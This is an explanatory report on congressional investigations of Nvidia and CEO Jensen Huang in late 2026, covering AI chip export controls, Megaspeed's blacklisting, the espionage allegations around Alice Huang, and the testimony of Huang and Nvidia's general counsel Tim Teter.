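# Prospects for Further Congressional Scrutiny of Nvidia After Jensen Huang's December 2026 Testimony

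## Why was Nvidia's chief executive questioned by Congress in December 2026?

Nvidia is an American company that designs the chips many developers use to train and run large AI systems. On 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered questions for three hours at a public hearing of the Senate Banking Committee. Senators from both parties asked how Nvidia's best chips had reached China, where US rules forbid selling them without a government licence. They also asked about Alice Huang (no relation), a Chinese businesswoman he had an affair with. She used to run Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore and a large Nvidia customer, and some US officials suspect she worked with Chinese intelligence. Two House committees had questioned him in private two days earlier.

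The evidence on the chips is much better than the evidence on the spying. The public record on the chips includes an official timeline of a federal investigation and a formal trade restriction against Megaspeed. The evidence of spying is mostly what unnamed officials told reporters, and those officials disagree.

### The chips and the rules on selling them

An advanced AI chip is a processor that does a huge number of simple calculations at the same time. Nvidia's are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which engineers first designed to draw images on screens. Training an AI model takes similar arithmetic, because it means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers until the model's output improves. Huang told the senators that Nvidia sells chips to companies that assemble the computers, and that the supply chain is "very complicated", according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen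 Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). A chip may therefore pass through several owners before anyone uses it.

The US restricts chip sales to China mainly because of what the Chinese state could do with the computing power. In a January 2025 notice in the government archive govinfo, US officials wrote that they were blacklisting a group of chip companies, several of them named Sophgo, because their chips furthered China's development of advanced weapons, weapons of mass destruction and high-tech surveillance. Lawmakers also cite the race to build better AI. NPR's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's week on Capitol Hill kicks off* (2026) quotes three House committee chairmen who complained in late November 2026 of the chips' "key role in advancing our foremost adversary's AI capabilities".

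The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these rules, called export controls. Sellers can apply for a licence, so the controls are not a total ban. Curi (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang got his CEO job back* that Commerce has approved some AI chip sales to China.

Most chip controls depend on the product and its destination country. The Entity List instead names particular foreign organisations, wherever they are. If a listed organisation is involved in a deal, extra licence requirements apply and most of the usual exemptions are unavailable, as BIS explains in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. The US can therefore cut off one company in Singapore without restricting sales to the whole country. A committee from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments, joined at times by the Treasury, generally decides who goes on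 the list.

Two ways around the controls come up again and again in the Nvidia case:

- **Diversion** is the movement of a controlled chip from its declared buyer or location to a forbidden one. The original sale can look perfectly lawful, with all the paperwork in order. BIS agents try to catch diversion through end-use checks, in which they visit a site to see whether the hardware is where the buyer said it would be.
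- **Remote access** is the use of chips in another country over a network, without importing them. A Chinese company might rent computing time from a data centre in Malaysia, for example. No chip crosses a border, so an inspector could find every server in its place and still not know who was using it.

### Megaspeed and its former chief executive

Megaspeed, which rents out computing power, has reportedly bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, according to Deutscher's *US intelligence agencies reportedly brief Congress about Alice Huang* (2026). Investigators suspect that some of those chips went on to China. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), the suspicion is that restricted chips were routed to Chinese buyers through arrangements meant to evade export controls.

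The Commerce and Justice departments set out the history of the case in a joint statement on 17 November 2026, which Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) summarises. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after detecting suspicious activity while monitoring for chip diversion. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list, and Commerce agents, working with Singaporean law enforcement, carried out an end-use check and interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive. The Justice Department later took over the lead in a criminal investigation. Megaspeed has said that Alice Huang left in August 2025.

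BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List only in November 2026, in a rule filed on the 23rd. The rule covers seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, including a subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist* (Bonifacic, 2026) notes that American firms, including Nvidia, now need a licence to sell technology to Megaspeed. Officials will presume that they should refuse applications.

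BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" of diversion and did not assert that any had occurred. The government can list a company without advance notice or public comment, so Megaspeed had no formal chance to contest the evidence first. Still, the listing shows that several departments considered the risk serious enough to cut the company off. Megaspeed maintains that its business is lawful and complies with US export controls, and it has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation. Bot Mutiny found no report of criminal charges against the company as of 24 November.

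Much less is known about Alice Huang herself. According to Tatlow's Newsweek article of 11 November, *What Kind of ‘Asset’ Was Alice Huang—and What Did China Want?*, she is a Chinese national whose Chinese name is Huang Le. Neither Newsweek nor Reuters could reach her, and her whereabouts were unknown at the time, so the denials of spying come from other people.

### Did she work for Chinese intelligence?

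The allegation became public on 29 October 2026, when The New York Times reported the relationship and wrote that Alice Huang had been "found to be passing intelligence" to China. Nvidia first said the contact between the two was ordinary business, according to Free Press Journal's *Alice Huang, Close Friend Of Nvidia’s Jensen Huang, Is Believed To Be*. Jensen Huang has since admitted to an affair and apologised. An early version of the spying claim came from Tatlow, who wrote that US intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang was an asset of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian spy agency. An asset helps an intelligence service without being one of its officers.

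Later reporting was more cautious. The fullest account is AsiaOne's *US officials divided over Chinese spying allegations following Jensen Huang's return* (2026), a Reuters story of 26 November that drew on five unnamed people. According to them, senior officials agreed on the underlying facts, including that Alice Huang had been in contact with people associated with the MSS, and disagreed about what those facts meant:

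- The FBI, which handles counterintelligence cases, assessed that the intelligence does not show her to be an officer or an asset of Chinese intelligence.
- The CIA's view was that the reporting does not clearly show that she held sensitive national security information or passed it to China, though new evidence might still emerge. Its analysts put her contact with the MSS down to Chinese law, which requires citizens to cooperate with the intelligence services.
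- Some other officials thought the contact itself pointed to cooperation with Beijing. A classified memo by Marco Rubio, who is both secretary of state and national security adviser, indicated that the MSS had recruited her, potentially as an asset. The New York Times first reported that memo.

Staff of the House and Senate intelligence committees received a similarly mixed account at a classified briefing on 24 November. Deutscher, drawing on The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal, wrote that the briefers "did not dispute" that Alice Huang had gathered information for China. They also said there was no evidence that the MSS had directed her to start the affair. Officials reportedly doubted that she had passed on anything significant. The briefers considered Kang Wei, a businessman they believe to be her husband, more important than her and described him as a Chinese intelligence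 asset. They left out the most sensitive material and the Rubio memo, and the staff asked for a copy of the memo.

John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, first commented publicly on the subject on 5 December. Asked about Alice Huang's alleged links to the MSS, he said that "any Chinese national is subject to Chinese law" and must share information with the state. Republic World's *CIA Chief Flags China's Intelligence Links In Nvidia Chip Controversy* (2026), following The New York Times, presented this as broad confirmation of the links. Clarke (2026), in *No, New York Times*, objected that a remark about all Chinese citizens confirms nothing about any particular one. Ratcliffe's wording supports this objection. Clarke explains that China's National Intelligence Law obliges citizens to help but sets no specific penalty for declining, and he calls it "preposterous" to infer that every citizen is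 working for the intelligence services.

A day later, CBS News' *DOJ investigating Alice Huang for potential foreign agent violations, sources say* reported that the Justice Department is investigating Alice Huang over possible foreign-agent violations, separately from the inquiry into chip exports. Inquisitr's *Alice Huang* (2026), relaying the CBS report, named the two laws involved. The Foreign Agents Registration Act generally requires people who act for foreign interests in the US to register with the government, and Section 951 of the federal criminal code covers undeclared agents of foreign governments. Attorney General Todd Blanche said that prosecutors had no evidence to charge Jensen Huang or anyone else at Nvidia.

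The reporting supports the claim that Alice Huang had contact with the MSS fairly well, since officials who disagree about what the contact means accept that it took place. Officials inside the government still dispute whether she was an asset. The claim that she handed over anything important has the weakest support. China denies the espionage allegations altogether. Jensen Huang told House members on 1 December that he had not believed her to be a spy and did not think he had ever given her confidential information, according to *Nvidia's Huang rejects spy allegations in U.S. congressional hearing* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. He added that the US government had never given him a defensive briefing about her. Officials use these briefings to warn people that a foreign intelligence service may be taking an interest in them.

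The affair matters to Congress for two reasons. Curi reported that lawmakers wanted to examine whether the relationship, or other behaviour by Huang, had weakened Nvidia's compliance with the export controls in its dealings with Megaspeed. Huang also held a security clearance, and Ratcliffe said that he should have reported the relationship while he had the clearance. Republic World relays a New York Times report that Huang lost it days after his removal from Nvidia in November.

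### From the June invitation to the December hearing

Congressional interest in Nvidia's China business is older than the scandal. On 4 June 2026, almost five months before the first report about Alice Huang, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Huang as ranking member of the Banking Committee, that is, the senior member of its minority party. Warren (2026) invited him to a public hearing on 11 June, to give Nvidia's views on export controls and to testify about its business in China. It was an invitation, with no legal force behind it. The public hearing with Huang came almost six months later, after a much more eventful autumn:

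| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 June | Warren invites Huang to testify on 11 June |
| 29 October | The New York Times reports the relationship and the intelligence allegation |
| 12 November | Huang resigns as Nvidia's president and chief executive |
| 17 November | Commerce and Justice publish their timeline of the Megaspeed investigation |
| 23 November | Nvidia's board reinstates Huang; BIS files the rule that puts Megaspeed on the Entity List |
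| 24 November | Intelligence officials brief congressional staff |
| 1 December | Two House committees question Huang in a closed, transcribed interview |
| 2 December | The same committees question Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel |
| 3 December | Huang testifies in public to the Senate Banking Committee |

Huang was out of his job for eleven days. NPR reported that President Trump had lobbied for his return, though Huang denies that the president pressured the board. The chairmen of the House committees on foreign affairs, China and intelligence, all Republicans, made clear that they still had questions after his reinstatement. Huang agreed to the House interview only after repeated requests, according to Curi.

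Huang said in his opening statement to the House members that Nvidia had complied with all applicable export controls and had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it believed would divert them. He also said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted any chips to China. Two days later he told the senators that he now believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips. The statements are compatible because he was speaking to the House about one customer and Nvidia's own knowledge, and to the Senate about the trade as a whole.

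### The committees involved

Four committees have a direct stake in the inquiry. Senate rules give the Banking Committee jurisdiction over export controls, which is why it held the public hearing.

| Committee | Chair in December 2026 | What it oversees | Part in the inquiry so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Banking | Tim Scott, Republican | Export controls, along with banking and housing | Public hearing of 3 December |
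| House Foreign Affairs | Brian Mast, Republican | Export controls and foreign policy | Interviews of 1 and 2 December |
| House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party | John Moolenaar, Republican | Competition with China; it investigates and recommends, but does not send bills to the House floor | Interviews of 1 and 2 December |
| House Intelligence | Rick Crawford, Republican | The intelligence agencies | Staff briefing of 24 November |

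The Senate Intelligence Committee, whose staff attended the November briefing, oversees the same agencies from the other chamber.

House Intelligence was also supposed to take part in the interview with Huang, but on 30 November its ranking member, the Democrat Jim Himes, said that Crawford had excluded his own committee. Himes argued that the committee's regular intelligence briefings made it "uniquely positioned" to ask how the chips had got past the controls. The Reuters sources also said that the agencies had not shared the underlying intelligence reports with Congress. So the members who questioned Huang most closely about Alice Huang may well have known less about her than the officials arguing over her case.

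Himes said that the exclusion would not stop his committee from pursuing the matter "next year and beyond". On 1 December, before either appearance, NPR said the hearings would likely begin a long series of investigations. It expected these to cover Huang, Nvidia and the Trump administration's approach to chip exports once Democrats take control of both chambers in January. In *Jensen Huang Had a Brutal Hearing. It May Only Be the Beginning*, published in Time the day after the Senate hearing, Nix (2026) noted that members of both parties had pressed Huang on national security, his ties to Trump and Nvidia's dealings in China, and wrote that more congressional scrutiny could follow. Although NPR tied its forecast to the change of party control, the Senate hearing suggested that Republicans were interested too. Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, promised in his opening statement to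 find out "who knew what and when they knew it".

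## What do lawmakers still want to learn from Nvidia?

As of 8 December 2026, lawmakers still wanted to know what Nvidia knew about Megaspeed and when, whether Huang used the company to do Megaspeed favours, what Nvidia's directors knew when they took him back, and whether his public remarks about chip smuggling had been true. Huang faced questions under oath for almost twelve hours in the House and three in the Senate, and he often replied that he did not know or could not remember. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, remembered far more. By Teter's account, Huang was closer to the Megaspeed affair than he had suggested, but nothing the committees have highlighted from Teter's testimony establishes that either man knew of any diversion.

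### The two House interviews

Two House committees questioned Huang and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, in private and then published the transcripts. Huang's came out on 4 December. Teter's followed on 7 December and runs to 183 pages, according to CBS News' *House lawmakers release transcript of Nvidia general counsel Tim Teter interview*. The committees' Republican chairmen, Brian Mast and John Moolenaar, released each transcript with a joint statement and a list of the passages they thought mattered most. Both chairmen want stricter export laws, so they had a reason to pick the passages that look worst for Nvidia. But they gave page numbers that anyone can check, and the senior Democrats on the committees also questioned Huang, according to the Indian news agency IANS in *Republican House chairmen release Nvidia chief Huang's interview transcript* (2026).

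Huang said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, according to the chairmen's count in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). That is roughly one of these answers every three minutes. The total proves little, because a careful witness avoids guessing under oath and the head of a large company cannot know every customer.

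Some of Huang's answers are harder to excuse. He did not recall whether he held an active security clearance, whether he had told the government about his relationship with Alice Huang, or whether he was aware that Chinese intelligence services had an interest in Nvidia's chips. Two days later, he wrote in his Senate testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that he "of course" knew China wanted the most sophisticated AI chips. The two answers don't strictly conflict, since a country can want chips without using its intelligence services to get them, but that is a fine distinction for Nvidia's chief executive to make. Mast and Moolenaar accused him of "willful blindness to his role in our national security".

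### What did Nvidia know about Megaspeed, and when?

The chairmen come close to accusing Nvidia of negligence over Megaspeed. They wrote on 7 December of "real questions on whether NVIDIA maintained basic export control compliance systems". Huang said under oath that he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. The chairmen say he also claimed in the House interview to lack basic knowledge of Megaspeed.

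Teter supplied several of the missing dates. The entries credited to him below come from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Tim Teter Transcribed Interview* (2026) and the committee's earlier summary of the interview. The other entries come from the joint statement the Commerce and Justice departments published in November.

| Date | Event | Who says so |
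|---|---|---|
| When Megaspeed became a customer | Its ownership structure and lack of revenue raise no red flags at Nvidia | Teter |
| Late 2024 | Nvidia is aware that Commerce is checking on chips already shipped to Megaspeed | Teter |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed | Commerce and Justice |
| Spring or summer 2025 | Teter learns that Huang has met a Megaspeed lawyer about a Singaporean investigation of Alice Huang | Teter |
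| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list | Commerce and Justice |
| October 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list | Teter |
| November 2026 | Nvidia blocks sales to other companies in Alice Huang's network | Teter |

The two dates for the "no sell" list are four months apart, and nobody has publicly explained the difference. Teter also testified that Nvidia did not tell the US government that it had listed Megaspeed in June, so it is unclear where the officials got their date. Commerce was already investigating, so if Nvidia kept supplying Megaspeed until October, it did so for months after it knew that investigators were interested in the customer. Order and shipping records for those months would show whether it did.

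Teter ordered the block after Megaspeed refused to let Nvidia into its Malaysian facilities for compliance checks, and he told Huang "right away". If Teter is right, Huang knew by October 2025 that his own top lawyer no longer trusted Megaspeed enough to sell to it. A customer that refuses an inspection may be hiding diverted chips, but it may also be hiding something else or protecting its clients' privacy. Huang could therefore have heard about the refusal and still not believed that Megaspeed was a smuggler, but it would be harder to explain how he lacked basic knowledge about the company.

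Nvidia's earlier checks look weak on this account. A buyer without revenue can only pay for billions of dollars' worth of chips with somebody else's money. Its ownership structure was therefore the obvious thing to investigate, and according to Teter it raised no concern. He also said that in 2025 he might not have taken a failure to locate as many as fifty Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. (Blackwell is a newer and more powerful generation than the H200.)

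Teter confirmed that Nvidia can see the customers of its original equipment manufacturers (OEMs), the companies that build its chips into servers. But he said it does not automatically tell OEMs when it puts a company on the "no sell" list. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), Nvidia may not have told OEMs supplying South-East Asia about its sales block. A blocked company could then, in principle, buy the same chips from an OEM that did not know about the block. None of the published highlights establishes that Megaspeed did this.

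*Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang told the Senate Nvidia is still investigating companies linked to Megaspeed, including some it had learned about only from recent press reports. In the closed interview, Moolenaar had asked Teter whether it surprised him that the media knew more about Nvidia's customers than the company did.

### Did Huang seek favours for Megaspeed?

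Mast and Moolenaar also raised the more serious possibility that Jensen Huang had Nvidia "take improper actions on behalf of Megaspeed and Alice Huang". They base this mainly on events in 2025.

Teter testified that Raymond Teh, a senior vice president, emailed him about a meeting on Singapore's investigation of Alice Huang. Jensen Huang attended, along with Jay Puri, Nvidia's head of worldwide sales, and a Megaspeed lawyer. The committee's first summary also lists Alice Huang and Teh as present. Teter understood that senior executives wanted him to "find out what's going on". He spoke to Alice Huang and the Megaspeed lawyer, probably within days. He then asked BIS about its own investigation and later told Megaspeed's lawyer about those conversations.

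Teter's contact with BIS may have been innocent, since a supplier has good reason to find out why a large customer is in trouble with the police. *Howard Lutnick's Nvidia testimony* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Teter said he contacted BIS to establish what was happening and to see whether Nvidia could provide information. He did not believe he had encouraged Commerce to add Megaspeed to the Entity List or discouraged it from doing so. Nvidia eventually cut Megaspeed off, which suggests it was not trying to do the company a favour.

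Self-protection is a weaker explanation for Teter reporting back to Megaspeed's lawyer, because Nvidia could protect itself by asking questions without passing the answers to the company under investigation. How bad this looks depends on what he passed on. He may have had little to tell if BIS refused to discuss the case, but if he learned anything about the evidence or the targets and passed it on, Megaspeed could have used it to prepare.

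Asked under oath whether Huang wanted him to approach the government as a favour to Alice Huang, Nvidia's general counsel, Teter, replied that one "must consider the possibility". It is striking that he would not rule it out, but he was talking about another man's motives. Teter also said he had "personal feelings" about Huang's return to the company, partly because he believed Huang had withheld information from him. He may therefore be more candid than a loyal subordinate would be, but he also has a grievance and an interest in presenting his own calls to BIS as something his superiors wanted.

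The evidence is weakest on whether the request came from Huang himself. The committee attributes it to "senior NVIDIA executives". Huang told the House that he had discussed Megaspeed with Teter but did not recall the details. In his written Senate statement, he does not say whether he asked anyone to help Alice Huang or her company. A message from Huang asking for that help would be much stronger evidence for the accusation than anything made public so far.

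In May 2026, seven months after the date Teter gives for the block, Alice Huang asked for a government affairs job at Nvidia while Jensen Huang was in Beijing. The committee's two summaries differ on whether she asked him or a group of employees. She did not get the job.

The chairmen's 7 December statement also covers favours to Chinese technology companies. Teter testified that in early 2026 BIS sent him draft security conditions for selling H200 chips to China. He showed them to Alibaba and ByteDance, and perhaps to Tencent and Baidu, gathered their proposed changes and presented their position on a call with US officials. The chairmen describe this as helping Chinese companies negotiate the conditions. On Teter's account, though, BIS supplied the draft and asked him to join the call, so the criticism applies at least as much to the government. The Chinese companies also asked Nvidia to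 use two intermediaries, Maginfra and New Matrix. When the House questioners raised reports that the two might be smuggling fronts, Teter questioned whether preventing diversion inside China mattered, although conditions that limit which Chinese companies may use a chip depend on preventing it.

### Did Teter contradict Huang?

The House Foreign Affairs Committee found in a summary that the two men's testimonies appeared to conflict on multiple issues, according to *Highlights From Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before Congress* (Wang, 2026). Neither full transcript was public at the time, so outsiders could not check the charge. Newsweek reported the same charge from a House committee chair.

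The highlights that the chairmen have since published support a narrower claim. Huang claimed to know little about Megaspeed. Teter placed him in a meeting about its former chief executive's legal trouble, and said he told Huang promptly about the sales block. These accounts differ, but if Huang said he did not recall an event, Teter's memory of it does not show that Huang lied. To show that, investigators would need evidence that Huang did remember, such as a recent message in which he discussed the meeting. Where he flatly denied something, a single document could be enough.

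In their joint statement of 7 December, Mast and Moolenaar praised Teter's "candor" and wrote that his interview had left them with "more questions" and "a clear need for further investigation". They did not repeat the word "contradict". The published evidence supports their statement better than it supports the original charge.

### What did the board know before it reinstated Huang?

Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, pressed Huang on whether he had misled Nvidia's directors. Huang replied that he "did not volunteer" his affairs to the board or the company, and that the board had not asked him directly about the relationships until recently. Ricketts told him, "I don't believe a single word that you say."

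Huang concedes in his answer that he kept information from the directors for some time, but he does not say exactly what they had learned by 23 November, when all ten voted to rehire him. The affair and the spying allegation were public by then, so they plainly knew the outline. It is less clear what they knew about Megaspeed. Teter could have told them about the refused inspection, the block and his own conversations with BIS, and lawmakers will want to find out whether he did.

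The board's reversal makes the question more pressing. Six days before the vote, chairman Harvey Jones told investors that the board did not intend to bring Huang back, according to *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (Huamani and Chan, 2026). When the directors reversed themselves, they cited "input from senior levels of the United States government". *Nvidia Brought Jensen Huang Back on Washington’s Word* (Jackson, 2026) reports that they said they were now confident his return posed no national security risk. Trump said his administration had given them the assurances they requested.

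The officials the directors trusted disagreed about whether Alice Huang was an asset of Chinese intelligence. The directors may have been right to trust them, since they could read intelligence that the board could not, but if the board heard only the reassuring view, it had much less reason to be confident. BIS also filed the rule blacklisting Megaspeed on the day of the reinstatement, and it is not publicly known whether anyone had warned the directors about it.

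Some corporate governance experts have called on the whole board to resign, Huamani and Chan report. Kathleen Day, who lectures at Johns Hopkins University's business school, called it "crazy" to give in to pressure and bring back someone who had hurt the company's reputation. Whether directors served their shareholders well is mostly a matter for shareholders and courts. Congress has a better claim to ask about the national security assurances, because the government gave them.

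### Were Huang's public statements accurate?

In 2025, while Nvidia was seeking licences to send chips to China, Huang told reporters, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." He pointed out that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons, so nobody would be carrying one off in a backpack. On another occasion he said that customers knew diversion was forbidden and wanted to keep buying, so "they monitor themselves very carefully". Both quotations come from Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026).

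In March 2026 Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks, a Democrat and a Republican on the Banking Committee, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to investigate whether the remarks had influenced the decision to grant Nvidia's licences. Prosecutors had just charged three men tied to an Nvidia customer with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of AI servers into China. At the December hearing Warren went further and accused Huang of having "repeatedly lied to the American people" and to his investors (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

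Huang no longer defends the substance of the 2025 remark. By the chairmen's account, in the House interview he declined to repeat his earlier denials and, after several follow-up questions, acknowledged evidence of smuggling. He told the Senate, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled", but he defends his honesty. *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* (Bell, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I made statements that were truthful."

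Both could be true if he changed his mind as evidence came in. The criminal charges and many of the press reports about Megaspeed came after 2025. But he originally said there was no evidence, which is a much broader claim than saying that he had seen none or that it was inconclusive. Nvidia knew by late 2024 that Commerce was checking on Megaspeed's chips, and by May 2025 it had received a request for its sales records. An investigation suggests that officials had seen some sign of diversion, though it doesn't prove that any took place.

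The argument that the machines are too heavy to smuggle was weak even at the time, because smugglers can ship a two-ton machine as ordinary freight with a false buyer or destination on the paperwork. The remark about customers monitoring themselves now looks just as weak, since Megaspeed later refused to let Nvidia check its sites.

To judge whether Huang misled anyone, lawmakers need to know when he first saw credible evidence of smuggling and when Commerce made its licensing decisions. The accusation is serious if he had seen that evidence before officials decided but didn't correct his denial, and the officials relied on it. Warren told reporters that an important part of the investigation would be whether any of Huang's actions were criminal. A Justice Department official said on the day of the hearing that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

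### Can smuggling and Nvidia's denial both be true?

Huang told the senators it was his "belief" that Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China or would do so. This is compatible with his admission about smuggling because the denial covers only what Nvidia believed when it made a sale, not what happened to the chips afterwards.

Suppose Nvidia sells a chip to a server maker in Taiwan. The server maker builds it into a server and sells that to a data centre company in Malaysia, which secretly and illegally ships it to China. Nvidia's own customer did nothing wrong, and Nvidia may never have suspected the Malaysian company. Huang said the smuggling happened at about this point in the chain, after computer manufacturers had bought the chips and built them into systems. When Senator Andy Kim asked him about companies that rent out computing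 power, Huang answered that "obviously they're not my customers".

Huang's claim would therefore fail if investigators found a sale that Nvidia made after its responsible staff had concluded that the customer was diverting chips. Proof that Megaspeed diverted chips or that Nvidia ran careless checks would not be enough. The clearest evidence would be an internal warning dated before the sale, or messages in which a salesperson discussed the true destination with the buyer. Shipments to Megaspeed after the sales block would be awkward but not decisive, because Teter says he imposed the block over a refused inspection.

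Huang's wording is also narrower than the issue lawmakers care about. He spoke of his own belief about what the company believed, so an employee could have known about a diversion without making his testimony dishonest. Teter accepted a somewhat broader duty, agreeing that Nvidia should not ship to an OEM if it knew that the OEM would supply a cloud company that was diverting chips. The export regulations go further still, defining knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, which officials can infer from a person's deliberate avoidance of the facts. So Nvidia could have believed that no customer was a smuggler and still be in legal trouble if it believed this only because it had refused to look. The weak checks on Megaspeed matter most under this standard, though carelessness alone does not meet it.

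### What happens next for the company?

Lawmakers had announced or proposed several further steps by 8 December. They differ a good deal in how firm they are.

| Step | Status on 8 December 2026 | What the public would see |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia preserves its records | **Ordered:** Tim Scott announced the demand at the hearing on 3 December | Nothing, unless a committee later obtains and publishes the records |
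| Huang appears before House Intelligence | **Scheduled** for 10 December; the committee's chairman had first **requested** 9 December | Only what members or Huang can say afterwards without revealing secrets |
| Nvidia's directors receive subpoenas | **Suggested** by Ricketts | Testimony, if the committee holds it in public or releases a transcript |
| The House committees investigate further | **Suggested** by Mast and Moolenaar, with no date or further Nvidia witness named | Probably more transcripts, if they follow their recent practice |

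Scott's preservation demand may turn out to be the most useful of these. In his opening statement, he said he would demand that Nvidia keep all documents, records and correspondence on the matters before the committee, "no matter how tangential you may deem them to be". Nvidia does not have to hand anything over at this stage. The demand is meant to ensure that the records still exist if a committee asks for them later, perhaps under new leadership.

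Scott's demand matters more because Huang routinely deletes his messages, a practice the House chairmen highlighted from his interview. Deleting messages can be an ordinary habit, and nothing in the published highlights suggests that he did it to obstruct an inquiry. The demand cannot recover deleted messages, but the people who received them may have kept them. Judging by Teter's account, obvious records to check include Teh's email about the meeting with Megaspeed's lawyer, Teter's correspondence with that lawyer, and the shipping records from June to October 2025. Minutes of the November board meetings would help lawmakers understand the reinstatement.

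Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of House Intelligence, first asked Huang to return on 9 December, according to BriefTea's *Huang asked to return for classified briefing on 9 December*. Huang apparently did not know whether he still had a security clearance, and Crawford assured him the committee would help him get one in time. Political Wire's *Jensen Huang Expected to Testify for Third Time* (2026), quoting Politico, gave the date as 10 December and described a closed, classified hearing. Huang has also met separately with Jim Himes, the committee's senior Democrat, a meeting that angered Crawford, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Huang meets with top Democrat on House Intelligence Committee*.

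A classified hearing would let members ask Huang about intelligence that the other committees could not discuss with him. They would likely ask about his electronic devices. He told House staff that he did not believe Alice Huang had ever had unmonitored access to his phone or laptop, but then agreed that he had fallen asleep in, or stepped out of, a room where she could reach his devices. Nvidia trains employees to use loaner devices when they travel to certain countries. Asked about Huang taking personal devices to China, Teter said, "I don't know what Jensen was thinking," according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026).

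An opportunity to copy data is not evidence that anyone copied it. The intelligence agencies may know more than Huang does about whether anyone did, and about Kang Wei, the alleged Chinese intelligence asset whom Huang denied knowing. How much the hearing achieves will depend on whether the agencies share their underlying reports with the committee. They had not done so by late November, and the public may learn almost nothing even if they do.

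Subpoenaing the directors would be the most direct way to learn about the reinstatement. Members could ask each director what Huang disclosed, which officials called, and whether those officials mentioned the disagreement over Alice Huang. Individual testimony could also reveal doubts that a unanimous vote does not show. So far these subpoenas are one senator's proposal, whereas the Banking Committee has already authorised one for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

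## Why did scrutiny spread to the Commerce Department?

The Commerce Department enforces the export controls, but it did not blacklist a company it had been investigating since 2024 until 23 November 2026. Members of both parties want Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to explain the delay and say whether Nvidia influenced the investigation. As of 8 December, he was due to answer them at a public hearing on 17 December.

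Lawmakers have a strong case that Commerce was slow, because Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says openly that other departments had wanted the listing for months. The case that Nvidia caused the delay is much weaker and depends largely on a date the government has not published.

### How does a company get onto the Entity List?

The End-User Review Committee, made up of representatives from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury, makes the decision. Under the export regulations, it can act without proof of a crime if it has reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that a company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or that there is a significant risk it will.

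The regulations also set out the procedure:

1. Any member department can propose a company to the chair, who comes from Commerce.
2. The chair circulates the proposal to the other members.
3. The committee votes within 30 days of that, unless all the members agree to wait. A simple majority can add a company.
4. A department that dislikes the result can appeal to a more senior committee, then to a cabinet-level board and finally to the president.
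5. BIS publishes the decision as a rule.

Commerce therefore has no formal veto, but it could still stall, because the 30 days start only when a Commerce official circulates the proposal, and Commerce staff write the rule.

### What happened between 2024 and November 2026?

The official dates come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026). The table adds the later events that lawmakers are asking about.

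| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation into Megaspeed | Joint statement |
| May 2025 | Investigators ask Nvidia for its sales records | Joint statement |
| June 2025 | BIS agents and Singaporean police inspect Megaspeed and interview Alice Huang | Joint statement |
| After the inspection, date unpublished | The Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal investigation | Joint statement |
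| August 2025 | Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, contacts BIS investigators | New York Times report |
| 29 October 2026 | The public learns about Jensen Huang and Alice Huang | New York Times report |
| 13 November 2026 | Bessent blames Commerce for the delay | His own public remarks |
| 23 November 2026 | BIS files the rule that blacklists Megaspeed | The rule |

The listing came 17 months after the inspection. It came 25 days after the first report about Alice Huang and only hours after Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

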